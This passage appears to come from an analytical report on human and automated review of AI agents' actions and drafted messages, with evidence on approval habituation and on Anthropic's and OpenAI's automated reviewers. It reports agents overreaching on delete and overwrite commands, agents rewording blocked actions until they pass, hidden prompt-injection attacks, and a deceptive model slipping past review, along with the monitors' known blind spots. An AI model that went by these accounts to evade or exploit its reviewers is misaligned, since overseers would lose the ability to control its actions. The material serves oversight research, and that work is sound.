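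An editing rate also does not show what people changed. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each AI note and deleted a median of zero. They were mostly filling gaps, which is weak evidence that they would notice and remove a false statement. Physicians in the planted-error experiment often edited a draft but left its error in place.

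Time records can mislead because different people handle different items. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that emergency clinicians spent 22 fewer seconds editing an AI-assisted note than an ordinary one. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's ordinary notes, using the 164 clinicians who wrote both. The clinicians who used the AI most may have been faster editors. Time records can also mislead because many systems measure the time from a message's arrival to the decision, and the message may sit unread for most of that time.

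Reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check can be informative, but they have limits. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI for documents said they checked about 70% of its outputs line by line. Nearly two thirds had found at least one clinically relevant error, and those who trusted the AI more tended to check less.

Records of harm discovered later come closest to measuring what an organisation cares about, but they are incomplete. In the public reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers, since ordinary users can't report damage they haven't noticed. Similarly, a customer who receives the wrong refund deadline may never find out. When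 a customer does complain, the company needs to check its logs to see whether the filter held the message for review, because a reviewer isn't responsible for a bad reply that was never held.

### Approvals and standing permissions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it also thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. The rate may have risen because users became less careful, the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or different people were using it.

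The approval rate also leaves out actions that people are no longer asked to approve. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules cover programming languages such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

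A narrow standing permission for a harmless command should lower the approval rate, because it removes prompts that the user would have approved anyway and leaves the doubtful ones. A broad permission removes doubtful prompts too. The mix of prompts behind the 97% approval rate therefore changes as users add permissions, so a company that lets reviewers grant them should report how many messages skip the queue as well as the share that reviewers approve.

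Users can turn off approval prompts and still oversee an agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of their trust in the agent may have been justified. Anthropic found that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

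This way of working is riskier for messages, which are harder to undo than edits to a file.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting it. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission prompts. The same users evidently do refuse some requests, so a general unwillingness to refuse the agent doesn't explain why they approve 97% of individual prompts.

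Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users look at plans more closely, which they might do for several reasons. A plan appears at the start of a task, when the user is thinking about what they want, while prompts interrupt other work dozens or hundreds of times a day. A plan is also easier to judge because it describes the work in ordinary language, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that command prompts often leave out the command's effects. Rejecting a plan causes little disruption because the agent has not done anything yet, but refusing a command can stall a half-finished task.

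However, rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it, so a user who prefers a different design will reject a safe plan. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were harmful or how many harmful plans people approved. The 39% figure therefore suggests that users engage with the plans, but it does not measure how often they catch harmful ones.

Drafted messages are as easy to read as plans, but reviewers receive them as often as approval prompts. For bulk messages, a company could have someone review the plan first. For example, before the AI writes 500 renewal offers, a manager could approve the list of recipients, the discount and the conditions. The filter would then hold any email that didn't match them. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the rest, since the AI could write a misleading sentence without breaking the agreed terms.

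### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Totals like Anthropic's combine people who have just started with people who have approved thousands of prompts, so following the same reviewers over time is a better way to look for habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody reviews before a project adopts them. The study covered pull requests that AI agents submitted to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub over about seven months in 2025. It analysed 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests.

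They then sorted the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at that point, and divided them into ten groups.

| Measure | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

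Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of comments fell by 22%. These approval rates are far below Claude Code's because GitHub reviewers can also comment without making a decision, as they did in about 61% of the earliest reviews and 52% of the latest.

In a simpler comparison, Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history in half and found a smaller effect, with approval rising from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. This is probably the safer estimate, because every reviewer contributes to both halves, while the busiest reviewers may supply more of the last tenth. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often and 20% did not change.

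The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Reviewers may have had a longer backlog or left agents' pull requests until last, so the longer wait doesn't necessarily mean that they read more slowly.

#### Had reviewers simply become more lenient?

If reviewers had relaxed their standards for everyone, they would also have approved more code written by people. Yu and colleagues checked this with 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human code. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same data on agents, reports no clear trend in the human rate, but neither account shows a rise.

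General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the comparison is between groups. Only 26 reviewers had enough reviews in both periods to compare individually. The human-written code may also have changed. If developers gave more of the easy jobs to agents, the jobs left for people would have been harder and needed more discussion.

#### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits the results. They reason that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely. The reviewers in the study also commented less, and comments fell most among those whose approval rates rose most.

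The weakness of this argument is that the number of comments doesn't show how closely reviewers looked. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone's attention stayed the same. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025. The reviewers halved their requests for changes, but reviewers with constant standards would have done the same if the share of pull requests that needed changes had halved.

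GitHub also lets people review the same pull request several times. A reviewer who comments twice before approving has an approval rate of 33%, and one who comments once before approving has a rate of 50%, though both approve every change in the end. Agents that needed fewer rounds of correction would therefore raise the approval rate.

Other checks suggest that the reviewers changed. The typical pull request did not become smaller, and in a statistical model, approvals were more strongly associated with each reviewer's experience than with the date. Reviewers who dealt with several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which makes it less likely that one improved product caused the trend. But experience can justify such a change, since someone who has reviewed fifty of an agent's code changes may have learned which tasks to give it and where it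 usually makes mistakes.

The study cannot settle the matter because it did not measure code quality. The researchers would have needed to count the defects found later in approved code, or to plant some. Looking more closely at the comments did not help much either. Their median length was 11 words, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* reports that measures based on word choice failed to detect a shift this small.

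Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, showing them their approval trend beside data on later defects, and rechecking long runs of approvals. For messages, how long a run must be to look suspicious depends on the share of bad messages in the queue. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad messages and never refuses a good one has about a 7% chance of approving any given 20 messages in a row under the original filter in the earlier example, and about a 46% chance under the looser filter.

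### When clinicians stop heeding alerts

Hospitals have a longer record of this problem. Their software warns clinicians when a prescription may interact with another drug or when a patient is due for a test. Overriding an alert means proceeding despite the warning, so a rising override rate corresponds to a rising approval rate for held messages. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, clinicians at two large medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Many overrides are correct, such as when a patient has already taken the drug without trouble, so these rates are as ambiguous as approval rates.

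Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined factors associated with low acceptance of reminders about recommended care. Over three and a half years, 112 primary care clinicians in New York received almost 1.3 million of these reminders, and the typical clinician accepted about 19%. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

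If the first relationship were causal and held at every level, adding reminders would soon reduce the total number that clinicians follow. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five to 9.8%, or 0.49. This is the same reversal as with the looser message filter. However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways.

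The study found no link between acceptance of reminders and the number of patients or visits a clinician had, which suggests that being busy was not the main problem. Acceptance of six new reminders also did not decline in the months after their launch, as it should have if people simply stop noticing familiar alerts. However, an earlier study it cites found that acceptance of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Familiarity may reduce acceptance more when an alert serves a purpose other than the doctor's own.

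Later work also considers the timing and number of alerts. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because it was unrelated to why they had opened it. In a British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10, though the findings relied partly on the nurses' own accounts.

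For a message queue, the findings on repeats are the most useful. If a filter holds every reply in a long conversation because the customer once mentioned a refund, the reviewer will see the same hold reason repeatedly. The system could instead show the earlier decision and hold a later reply only if it contains a new promise, amount or recipient. This would remove the least informative holds without giving the AI general permission to discuss refunds.

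### AI drafts of replies to patients

Several health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, but in everyday use clinicians have not used most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, some of them of live use. In one, staff used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts. In another, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses to the group. Only 2.6% of the drafts in that study went out with little or no editing.

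The usual screen lets the clinician start from the draft or from a blank page. Ignoring the draft is easy, and the clinician has to write to the patient anyway. Refusing a permission prompt is more awkward, because the work stops until the user finds another way forward. This difference in design may explain much of the gap between 12% and 97%.

Clinicians may leave a draft unused because they dislike its tone, find it too long, or never look at it, so low use does not show that they catch the errors. The physicians who missed two thirds of the planted errors had been told to edit the drafts, so their results are a better guide to what happens once someone decides to use a draft.

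AI drafts have saved clinicians less time than hoped. In a 2023 pilot at Stanford, now mainly of historical interest, clinicians used 20% of the drafts and spent as long on messages as before, although they reported less workload and exhaustion. A study of 10,679 replies found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. Hu and colleagues note that these physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers research up to September 2025, similarly found that few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all drafts needed edits, and time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing an imperfect draft may be less tiring than starting from nothing, even if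 it takes as long.

#### How much editing reflects mistakes?

A Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the editing has little to do with errors. It compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Software matched the two sentence by sentence and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete to turn the draft into their own reply. The counts are estimates based on past and partly synthetic messages, since the hospital does not use the models on live ones.

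The best models would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24%. Clinicians disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with the best models. The method probably overstates editing in real use, because a busy clinician will often accept a reasonable draft that differs from what they would have written. Even so, the results suggest that heavy editing isn't proof of either bad drafts or careful review.

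Some differences were more serious. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training did so in 2%. The models were much more likely to offer an assessment or a treatment plan straight away. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) gives an example from the study, in which a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was still nauseous. The AI's draft suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Such a draft may contain no false statements, so a reviewer who checks each sentence for mistakes could approve it without noticing that a question is missing.

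Better models will probably change these figures. Most of the live studies used GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing where each draft came from. On a five-point scale, drafts from the hospital's standard records software scored 2.95, while those from two 2025 models with the hospital's own setup scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the newer drafts less. If clinicians use drafts more as quality improves, bad drafts will become rarer among those they send, and experiments on rare targets suggest that people then miss a larger share of the bad ones.

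### Dictated notes, where review worked

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and medicine by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that human review of an older kind of machine draft cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is the most encouraging result, and the paper presents it as evidence that clinicians' editing and approval make a real difference to AI drafts.

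The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. In 2016, 144 physicians dictated the notes, and the software only turned their speech into text. A professional transcriptionist then corrected each draft, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared 217 notes at each stage with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, including indirectly through a billing mistake or a lawsuit.

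| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 427, or 91%, before the physicians saw the notes. The physicians then reduced the remaining 41 by 20, or about half. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because the errors left for them had already survived one check and were probably harder to find. The physicians also added information to 27% of the notes, which a transcriptionist could not have done.

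Some physicians clearly did not read the notes closely before signing them. Transcriptionists mark words they cannot make out with a row of question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, and one for 146 days, by which time the physician may have remembered little of what they had said.

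Several features of the transcriptionists' work probably explain their success, although the study did not test them separately. Correcting text was their whole job. They had the recording, so they could compare the draft with what the physician had said instead of judging whether it sounded plausible. Drafts averaged almost 38 errors, or one every few lines, so transcriptionists had good reason to expect more. Many errors were also easy to see, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", and "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 d".

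Language models rarely make mistakes that look so odd. They write fluent notes that may leave something out or include something nobody said. O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. In one of the dictated notes, the physician prescribed oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, but the software omitted "as needed". Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician caught the error, so the signed note listed the opioid as a regular dose.

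A company could copy the transcriptionists' working conditions by giving trained reviewers the policy, the order record and enough time to check each reply against them. The frequent errors that kept transcriptionists alert would be harder to reproduce, since a company hopes its AI will make very few. If a busy manager signs off the reply a day later, the closer precedent is the physicians who left blanks unfilled.

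## Automated reviewers compared with people

A developer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of other work usually has few errors to find and nothing to check the proposed action against, unlike the transcriptionists who corrected dictated notes, who had a recording and plenty of errors to find. Anthropic and OpenAI now let an automated reviewer handle most of these approvals. The reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks what the first one proposes. Anthropic introduced its version in March 2026 for people who had turned the prompts off, and conceded that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully.

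In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had given the company's coding agent, Codex, standing permission to run any command beginning with "python". They also argue for keeping the reviewer separate from the agent doing the task, because an agent trained to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

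Productivity is the other motive. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes by morning, though nobody would have been awake to approve its commands.

### Anthropic's design, step by step

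In one example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs running on a shared system, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else. Auto mode would handle the deletion in five steps.

1. The system first checks whether the action needs a review at all. Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so the system allows both. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which are easy to undo, and anything covered by a narrow standing permission. It suspends broad permissions such as "any Python command". Deleting a job fits none of these categories, so it goes to the reviewer.
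2. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty rules, the exceptions to them and the user's request. The user never named this particular job, so the reviewer blocks the deletion.
4. The agent receives the denial with a reason, and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. It could ask the user which job to cancel.
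5. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the session.

In this system, the hold reason goes to the AI that proposed the action instead of to a person, as it would in a review queue. After most false alarms, the AI tries once more without taking up anyone's time. Without the limit on denials, the AI could keep rewording an action until the reviewer let it through.

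### What the slower second look gains and loses

Anthropic tested the design on real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

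The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some bad actions that the fast filter had caught. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from cases that really happened, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An instruction to "sort out this customer's complaint" is similarly unclear about whether the AI may promise a refund.

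If these rates carried over to messages, the fast filter alone would hold about 93 bad replies and 842 good ones in the earlier example of 10,000 replies, 100 of them bad. Both stages together would hold 83 bad replies and only 40 good ones. Queue precision would rise from 10% to about 68%, and reading the queue at a minute per message would take two hours instead of almost 16. But 17 bad replies would go out unread instead of seven.

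Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to find the reviewer's weaknesses. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate across those attacks and a second set it never saw had fallen from 12% to 7%. Much of the improvement came from giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. A reviewer of messages might likewise do better if it were told whether a recipient worked for the company.

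### Why the reviewer does not read the AI's justification

Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent has proposed. The system removes the agent's own commentary, because a sentence such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" might lead the reviewer to allow something it should block. It also removes the results of the agent's searches and file reads, where an attacker could hide instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. The miss rate was lowest when the reviewer saw only the proposed actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

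This limits what the reviewer can check. If the agent proposes to delete job "abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. The problem would be worse for messages. In the headphone example, the order record and the refund policy show that the promised refund is wrong, but a reviewer that saw only the request and the draft would have neither. A company could provide those records and keep the protection by having separate software fetch them, instead of passing on the drafting model's account of them.

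### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act freely. When it wants to do something outside, such as contact an unfamiliar website, it has to ask. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
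| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests. Only three requests led to an interruption, which is the basis for OpenAI's figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

The reviewer's approval rate of about 99% is higher than the 97% among Claude Code's users, but both are poor guides to how many bad actions get through. OpenAI calculated the reviewer's rate on actions that users had approved, so it measures agreement with people who may have been clicking by reflex. In separate safety tests, which are more informative, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used hidden instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile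 code. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real cases.

The designs also differ in what the reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. This can help it check where a detail came from, but also exposes it to the persuasive text that Anthropic removes. The reviewer stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

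Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to compare the two products by running 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in content that the agent would read. Anthropic reports that no attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Auto-review made a bigger difference, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

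### Serious harm in everyday sessions

Tests with planted or synthetic dangers, including the one with 1,053 testers, do not show whether automated review reduces harm in ordinary work. To find out, Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

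Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic checked.

This is the most realistic comparison available, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. One reason is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the software flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. At the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have the lower reported rate but slightly more harmful sessions overall. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which could give the software more to flag. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

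Auto mode was also still optional, so users chose when to use it. In March, Anthropic had said that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would have included more of the work where a mistake could destroy something important. Manual sessions can also include commands that ran without anyone reading them because the user had already granted broad permissions. Auto mode suspends those permissions, which could explain some of the gap.

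The grading could favour auto mode too. The automated reviewer typically errs by treating the user as having agreed to something they did not. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will count the resulting harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Finally, Anthropic was again assessing its own product. An outside group could settle much of this by randomly assigning similar users to each mode and having people grade a sample of all sessions without knowing which mode was used.

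### When the action is sending a message

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The safety data came from Claude Code alone, but the other apps also write emails and documents. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, which discussed the earlier change, Vonk (2026) pointed out that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it, whereas Vonk had chosen auto mode knowing what it did.

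Claude may still ask before sending email under the new default. In August, 9to5Google quoted a support page saying that Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, answers or forwards a Gmail message. On Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners decide whether members can turn this off. Anthropic's *Release notes* list no change to that setting between the October announcement and the end of November, but they don't mention the new default either, so it is unclear how the two interact. The rules are clearer for Claude Code, where Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that no mode automatically approves a tool for which the user has written an explicit "ask" rule. A company that wants a person to approve every email is safer setting such a rule where it can than relying on a default that may change.

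Claude Duet, a personal agent that Anthropic opened to a waiting list in October, combines automated and human review. It asks the user to approve potentially sensitive messages, payments and deletions, and shows the content and recipients, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* describes the preview as applying to messages generally. If only potentially sensitive messages need approval, a model decides which messages a person sees. A separate filter checks outgoing messages for private information. If it blocks one, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit the new version for approval.

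These reviewers look for actions that the user did not authorise and for information that should stay private. Neither check is designed to find false statements. If a shop tells its agent to answer emails about returns, an automated reviewer could approve the headphone reply because sending it is authorised, the recipient is correct and the text contains no secrets. The reply would still wrongly tell the customer that they have 60 days to return the headphones. The published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how many wrong messages such a system would stop.

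### Does a rare prompt get more attention?

The argument for removing routine approvals is that people will look harder at the few that remain. In *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, thezvi reasons that a user who sees a prompt in auto mode knows that something triggered it and so has reason to look carefully, but admits that some people will still approve it automatically.

The message example partly supports the argument. If reviewers spent their original 9.75 hours on the 123 replies held by both stages, they would have almost five minutes for each, and most of the replies would be bad. They would need to catch 87% of the bad ones to stop the same 72 as before. That seems achievable with five times as long per message, and research on rare targets suggests that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common.

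But human reviewers would see the 17 bad replies that the filter missed only in a random sample. Current products also don't pass most flagged actions to a person. In OpenAI's example, people saw three of the seven denials. The time saved mostly goes to other work rather than closer oversight, though that may be the right use of it.

### What people lose when nobody asks them

A person who approves each step, even carelessly, has some idea of what the agent has been doing, but someone called in after three denials, several hours into a task, has to work that out before judging the fourth attempt. Anthropic's earlier finding that experienced users approve less but interrupt more suggests that people can stay involved by watching, though nobody watches an agent that runs overnight. People may also get worse at judging actions they rarely see. The argument about saved attention depends on how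 well people decide the cases that still reach them, and neither company has published a measure of this.

Another objection is that two models may share blind spots. In March, Anthropic's reviewer was a Claude model, and OpenAI's is another Codex agent. In the "clean up the PR" case, an agent that takes those words as permission will propose the dangerous action, and a reviewer that reads them the same way will approve it. Neither company reports how often its two models make the same mistake. A company could measure this by giving its drafting model's real errors to reviewers from several developers and comparing which errors each one misses.

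Human review does not automatically solve this problem. In Anthropic's planted-command study, the testers stopped very few of the commands that the automated reviewer missed. A person adds protection when they have information the models don't have and time to use it, for example if they know that a manager has already refused the customer a refund.

Deliberate deception is harder for both human and automated reviewers to catch. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. They recommend also monitoring the model's reasoning.

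The last objection would remain even if the automated reviewer made fewer mistakes than people. When it approves a reply, no person has decided to send those words to that customer, so any responsibility must fall on whoever chose the system and its settings. A person who approves a reply without reading it has consented only weakly, but is still identifiable as someone who could have stopped it. Whether it is worth interrupting someone for this approval depends on whether they have a real chance to notice the problem.

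### The developers' advice on high-stakes work

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend keeping people involved where mistakes could be serious. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* suggests watching the work closely or returning to manual approval for tasks involving money, important files or "messages sent as you". OpenAI (2026) says that, within the company, everyday low-risk actions should run freely and higher-risk ones should stop for review, but its automated reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it.

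This advice is in tension with Anthropic's evidence that people approve most dangerous commands. It makes sense if "review" means reading a few important actions carefully, which people who use manual approval occasionally may well do. But someone who turns on manual approval for everything will soon face dozens of prompts a day again.

Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users don't let it approve communication with other people. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails. The Nuro engineer who runs agents overnight switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Mistral likewise puts functions that send or post in a higher-risk group than those that only read. One practical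 reason to keep approval on for email, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, is that the recipient will probably find a mistake before the sender does.

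## Making reviewers answerable for what they approve

Companies often have a person approve messages so that somebody can answer for each one, even where an automated reviewer might make fewer mistakes. But answering for a message can mean being named in a log, having to explain the decision, having to pay for the harm or being responsible for how the queue works, and these often fall on different people.

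### One wrong refund and four kinds of accountability

If a reviewer approves the headphone reply, which promises a $240 refund 15 days after the return period ended, the system logs the approval under the reviewer's name. This record shows whose account approved the message, but not whether that person was in a position to judge it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap for AI agents. Current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did.

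The head of support may have to explain to the finance department why the refund went out, and may never have seen the message. The company is probably liable first, because the promise went out in its name, although its contract with the software supplier might shift part of the cost. Whoever chose the filter, the screen and the staffing is responsible for the process. If a manager loosened the filter without hiring anyone, leaving reviewers 17 seconds per message, the manager made such mistakes much more likely.

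How liability is divided affects how carefully each party acts. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a user who decides how much effort to put into judging an algorithm's advice, and a manufacturer that decides how accurate to make the algorithm. It is best for the user to bear all the liability if they judge the algorithm's accuracy correctly. If the user overestimates it, moving some liability to the manufacturer can help, because the manufacturer then profits less from the user's misplaced trust and the user may check more. In a message queue, the user is probably the company rather than the reviewer, who has little say over which software to buy.

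### Does expecting to answer for a decision improve checking?

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the best-known experiment. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors.

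Skitka describes related experiments that suggest why in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In one, 80 students did the flight tasks with or without the aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew their other instruments were always right. Those who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Accountability may work by removing that feeling.

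Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that holding airline pilots accountable in simulated flights did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This was an after-the-fact comparison, so it may only show that conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Imposing accountability may have had little effect because pilots already feel responsible for their flights. Experienced support agents might likewise respond less than new ones to a warning that someone will ask about their approvals.

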